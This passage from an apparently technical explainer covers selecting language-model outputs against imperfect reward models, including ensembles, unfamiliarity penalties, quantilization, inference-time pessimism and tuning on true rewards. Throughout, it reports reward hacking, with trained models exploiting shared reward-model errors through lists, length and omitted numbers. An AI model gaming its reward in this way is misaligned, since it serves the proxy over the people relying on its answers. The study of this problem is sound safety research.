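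This condition is the reverse of admissibility. A* can use optimistic estimates because it measures the actual cost of the paths it finds, and VGB can likewise back out of a step if later values are poor. Pessimism would be the wrong choice for a proof search with an exact checker, where a low score might hide the only proof and a high one can only waste time. Best-of-n needs the pessimistic condition because it has no later measurement to correct an overrated answer. A program can use an optimistic estimate to explore and a pessimistic one to choose, much as explicit estimation search uses separate estimates for ordering and for its guarantee.

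A margin that is valid for 95% of random answers isn't enough. Among 100 draws, about five will have an L above their true reward, and these are more likely to be selected because their L is too high. To keep the chance of any failure below 1% in 1,000 draws, the margin may fail for only about one answer in 100,000. Confirming that by random testing would take about 300,000 labelled answers with no failures.

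### Ensembles of reward models

A common way to estimate u is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. The program can then score an answer by the mean of their scores minus the standard deviation, or by the lowest score. The lowest score is a valid lower bound whenever at least one model doesn't overrate the answer. If five models each overrated a tenth of answers independently, all five would overrate the same answer once in 100,000. But if every model overrates the same 1% of answers, the bound fails for those answers no matter how many models are used.

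Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how independent such models are. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then made five reward models from each pretrained model. Reward models trained on comparisons can place zero differently for each prompt, which makes the lowest or median score across models meaningless. The team therefore added a term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

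The 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining gave their top score to different answers from a set of 16 more than half the time. Averaging five of them therefore helped. On summaries of Reddit posts, judged by a larger reward model, the answers chosen by a single reward model beat the base model's 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble with shared pretraining reached 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining reached 90%. Taking the plain mean usually worked as well as combining the scores more pessimistically, which suggests that most of the gain came from averaging out noise.

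Reinforcement learning, which moves much further from the base model, exposed errors shared by all the reward models in the ensemble. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the preference data for a helpful assistant, but roughly half of the assistant's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles "mitigate, but do not eliminate, reward hacking".

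They explain this by how networks extrapolate. Ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but far from the training data the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Suppose five models score a bad answer at 0.95, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.05. The mean minus the standard deviation is 0.97, even if the true reward is 0.2. Selecting on this score makes the problem worse because it favors answers with a high mean and little disagreement, and a shared error produces both.

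Adding more reward models to an ensemble doesn't solve the problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a model tuned against the average of n unbiased reward models approaches the result of tuning against the true reward, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√n. But if the reward models share a bias, the tuned model converges to the result of tuning against the biased reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), training against several evaluators made the reward curve smoother than training against one, but GSM8K accuracy still rose and then fell while the ensemble's score kept rising.

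### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Disagreement is a poor guide far from the training data, so another approach is to estimate how far away an answer is. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adapted a technique from reinforcement learning, where programs explore by seeking out situations that a network predicts badly. They subtract the prediction error instead of rewarding it:

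L(y) = r̂(y) − k·‖P(y) − T(y)‖².

T(y) is a list of numbers from an inner layer of the reward model, and P is a small network trained to predict that list for typical answers from the base model. P should predict badly on unfamiliar answers, so their penalty should be large. Training P requires prompts but no correctness labels, and computing the penalty takes about as much work as computing the reward.

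They trained P on answers to GSM8K training questions and tested best-of-n with up to 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They used the OASST reward model, with which Huang and colleagues had also seen accuracy fall. The table gives the highest accuracy (%) at any n and the accuracy at n = 512. BigBench-Hard is a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

| Answers chosen by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, peak | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
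|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, using the penalty without the reward model worked best. So on those sets the penalty was a better score than the reward model's, and combining the two only reintroduced some of the reward model's errors.

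In one example from the paper, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000 answers, even though it ignored the required answer format. The penalty moved that solution down to 996th and raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the penalty favouring a familiar format.

The method may fail as a lower confidence bound because it relies on two links that are not guaranteed. It treats prediction error as a sign of unfamiliarity, and unfamiliarity as a sign of error in the reward model. The first link weakened with larger predictors, which matched T more closely even on unfamiliar answers. Accuracy at n = 512 was 78–80% with the larger predictors and 81–82% with the smaller ones. The second link fails when the base model often makes the same mistake, because P has seen many similar answers and the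 penalty is small. Yu, Wu and Block prove that their method beats best-of-n, but only for a linear reward and under assumptions that they call "somewhat strong".

### Quantilization

A margin for each answer is hard to justify, but a limit on selection needs much less information. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one such limit, quantilization, in a 2016 workshop paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer ranks the base model's answers by learned score and returns one at random from the top fraction q.

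This makes no answer more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base model. For any harm c(y) that is never negative, therefore,

expected harm = Σ P(y)·c(y) ≤ Σ (π(y)/q)·c(y) = (1/q) × the base model's expected harm.

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times the base model's, and with q = 0.01, it is at most a hundred times. The bound holds for every possible harm, including any that the learned score rewards, so selecting on that score can't invalidate it.

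Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful and always gets the highest score. Best-of-10,000 returns such an answer 63% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can also draw 10,000 answers, but it picks at random from the top 100, so it returns a harmful one 1% of the time. Drawing a million answers would not change that rate, because q stays fixed as the sample grows.

Quantilizers also achieve the highest expected learned score of any rule that satisfies the harm bound for every c. The bound caps each answer's probability at π(y)/q, and a quantilizer gives the full amount to the highest-scoring answers. With q = 0.01, it multiplies the probability of every answer in the top 1% by exactly 100. Best-of-100 also multiplies an answer's probability by at most 100, but it comes close to that only for the very highest scores. On average, the quantilizer's choice outscores 99.5% of the base model's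 answers, compared with 99.0% for best-of-100.

The same cap applies to good answers. If the one answer in 10,000 were the only correct solution, the quantilizer would return it 1% of the time, even with a perfect score. Hard problems often have solutions this rare, and for such problems an exact checker is far more useful than a cautious selection rule.

The guarantee is only as good as the base model. *When to use quantilization*, a later post, justifies the method by assuming that people may leave some failures out of a reward function, but not the mistakes they often make themselves. This assumption doesn't reliably hold for reward models. If 5% of the base model's answers share a feature that the reward model overrates, such as a list format, the top 5% by score may all have that feature. The post also finds that quantilization is the best choice only if some fairly common actions are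 much better than average. Otherwise, imitating the base distribution does better.

Another weakness MIRI lists is repeated use. If a program quantilizes each of 30 reasoning steps with q = ½, it may make a particular sequence of steps up to 2^30 (about a billion) times as likely. When decisions are independent and their harms add up, the total harm still at most doubles. But steps that are harmless individually can combine into a bad solution, so the program would have to apply the limit to whole answers.

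### Inference-time pessimism

A quantilizer treats everything in its top fraction alike, whether the scores there differ a little or a lot. Inference-time pessimism, the rule by Huang and colleagues, takes the size of the differences into account. It aims to return each answer with probability

π(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β).

The user chooses β, and the program sets λ so that the probabilities add up to 1. The program never returns answers that score below λ. For answers that score above λ, it multiplies the base model's probability by an amount that grows linearly with the score.

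Inference-time pessimism maximises the expected learned score minus a penalty, β(C_π − 1)/2. For a selection rule π, C_π is the ratio of the rule's probability to the base model's, averaged over the answers the rule returns. The penalty follows from a bound on the expected error, which is at most ε·√C_π, where ε is the root-mean-square error under the base model. The method therefore accepts a higher C_π only if the expected score rises by more than the penalty.

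The program doesn't need to list every possible answer. It works as follows, for rewards between 0 and 1:

1. Draw N answers and find the λ for which max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) averages 1 over them.
2. Set M = (1 − λ)/β, the largest multiplier that any answer could have.
3. Go through the answers in turn, accepting each with probability equal to its multiplier divided by M, and return the first one accepted.
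4. If none is accepted, return one more draw from the base model.

In the earlier example where 1% of answers score 0.95 but are worth only 0.45, and the rest score 0.9, best-of-100 returned an overrated answer 63% of the time. With β = 0.05, λ comes to 0.8505 and the multipliers are 0.99 and 1.99, so inference-time pessimism returns an overrated answer only 2% of the time. Drawing more answers doesn't change that. (If the 1% really had been worth 0.95, it would have returned them equally seldom, since it sees only the scores.)

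Many systems use exponential weights instead, multiplying each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r̂/β). With β = 0.05, this can make one answer e^20 (nearly 500 million) times as likely as another with the same base probability. The linear rule never multiplies an answer's base probability by more than 21.

Huang and colleagues proved that, once N exceeds a constant times log(1/(βε))/β,

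regret ≤ √C·ε + β·C + ε²/β,

up to a constant factor, where C is the coverage coefficient of the benchmark. N doesn't appear on the right, so the guarantee never gets worse as the sample grows. The true reward itself may still fall with N if it starts above the guaranteed level. Setting β to ε/√C makes the three terms equal, and the sum then matches the limit for any selection rule up to a constant.

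For C = 20 and ε = 0.005, with the constants set to 1, the recommended β is about 0.0011 and the bound is 0.067, compared with 0.28 from the general theorem for best-of-n. But this requires sampling about 11,000 answers instead of 770. A β that is ten times too large or too small raises the bound to about 0.25, so most of the advantage depends on knowing C and ε roughly. C and ε are averages under fixed distributions, so selection doesn't invalidate them, but they are as hard to find for a new prompt as for best-of-n.

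In the experiments, inference-time pessimism helped most where best-of-n had failed. On GSM8K with Phi-3-Mini and OASST, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% of its original value, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the stronger Llama-RM, best-of-n raised accuracy by 12.1% and pessimism by 12.0%. On MATH with Armo-RM, pessimism raised it by 26.7% and best-of-n by 21.7%. Many of the differences across tasks were within the margin of error, and the comparison slightly favoured pessimism because it used the best β for each combination. Huang and colleagues suspect that the two methods differ little on tasks with only right and wrong answers because best-of-n is already close to optimal on them.

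### Choosing the degree of caution for each prompt

A single value of β may restrict selection too much for some prompts and too little for others. *Best-of-Tails* therefore proposes a family of weights with a parameter *a* between 1 and 2. Near *a* = 1 the weights are exponential, and at *a* = 2 they are linear in the score, as in inference-time pessimism. The method uses the highest learned scores for each prompt to set *a*.

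It first measures how tightly these scores crowd towards the maximum of 1. If r₁, …, r_K are the K highest scores and r_{K+1} is the next one, then

κ = the average of log((1 − r_{K+1})/(1 − r_i)) over the K highest scores,

and a = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a constant. For example, take K = 2 and κ₀ = 0.1. Scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96 give κ = 1.04 and a = 1.91, which is close to the pessimistic end. Scores of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.60 give κ = 0.13 and a = 1.57.

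The method is based on the idea that strong selection is needed to pick out high scores when they are rare, but adds risk for little gain when they are plentiful. On GSM8K, MMLU, MATH and a set of general instructions, with up to 1,024 answers per prompt, it reached higher true rewards than inference-time pessimism and avoided the decline in true reward that best-of-n showed as the number of answers grew.

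However, κ depends only on the learned scores. A prompt with many excellent answers and a prompt with many overrated ones can produce identical scores, so the method treats them the same way. The method may adapt well if crowded scores usually go with large errors, but researchers have to check that against true rewards for each reward model. κ is also too noisy to rely on with fewer than about 50 answers.

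### Tuning against true rewards

HedgeTune, the method by Khalaf and colleagues, does use true rewards. It takes a sample of answers with both scores, converts each learned score to its rank u between 0 and 1, and looks for the n at which the expected true reward of best-of-n stops rising. Differentiating the formula for V(n) gives the condition

∫ Q(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·u^(n−1) du = 0,

where Q(u) is the average true reward at rank u.

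Solving this equation isn't always enough, because V can change direction more than once. In the earlier example with two rises, a program that stops at the first solution would choose n = 3, although n = 100 is better. Computing V for every permitted n and choosing the n with the highest V avoids this and uses the same data.

HedgeTune can also keep n fixed and tune how sharply the program favours high scores. At the best setting, rank and true reward are uncorrelated among the returned answers, so favouring higher ranks further brings no gain. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relation between learned and true reward in the top 5%. From about n = 50, the tuned rule earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one and tuned selection on 800 prompts. Tuning found the peak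 in cases where the true reward rose and then fell. The best setting was not to select at all when the learned score was misleading.

The labels must cover the answers that selection would return. With 10,000 labelled answers drawn at random, only about ten are in the top 0.1%, and these largely determine the estimate of V at n = 1,000. Labelling the winners of best-of-1,000 runs is more informative, because it measures errors after selection. Judging 400 winners right or wrong gives an estimate of accuracy to within about five percentage points. That is enough to notice a decline like the one with OASST, but a harmful answer that wins once in 1,000 runs would probably not appear among the 400.
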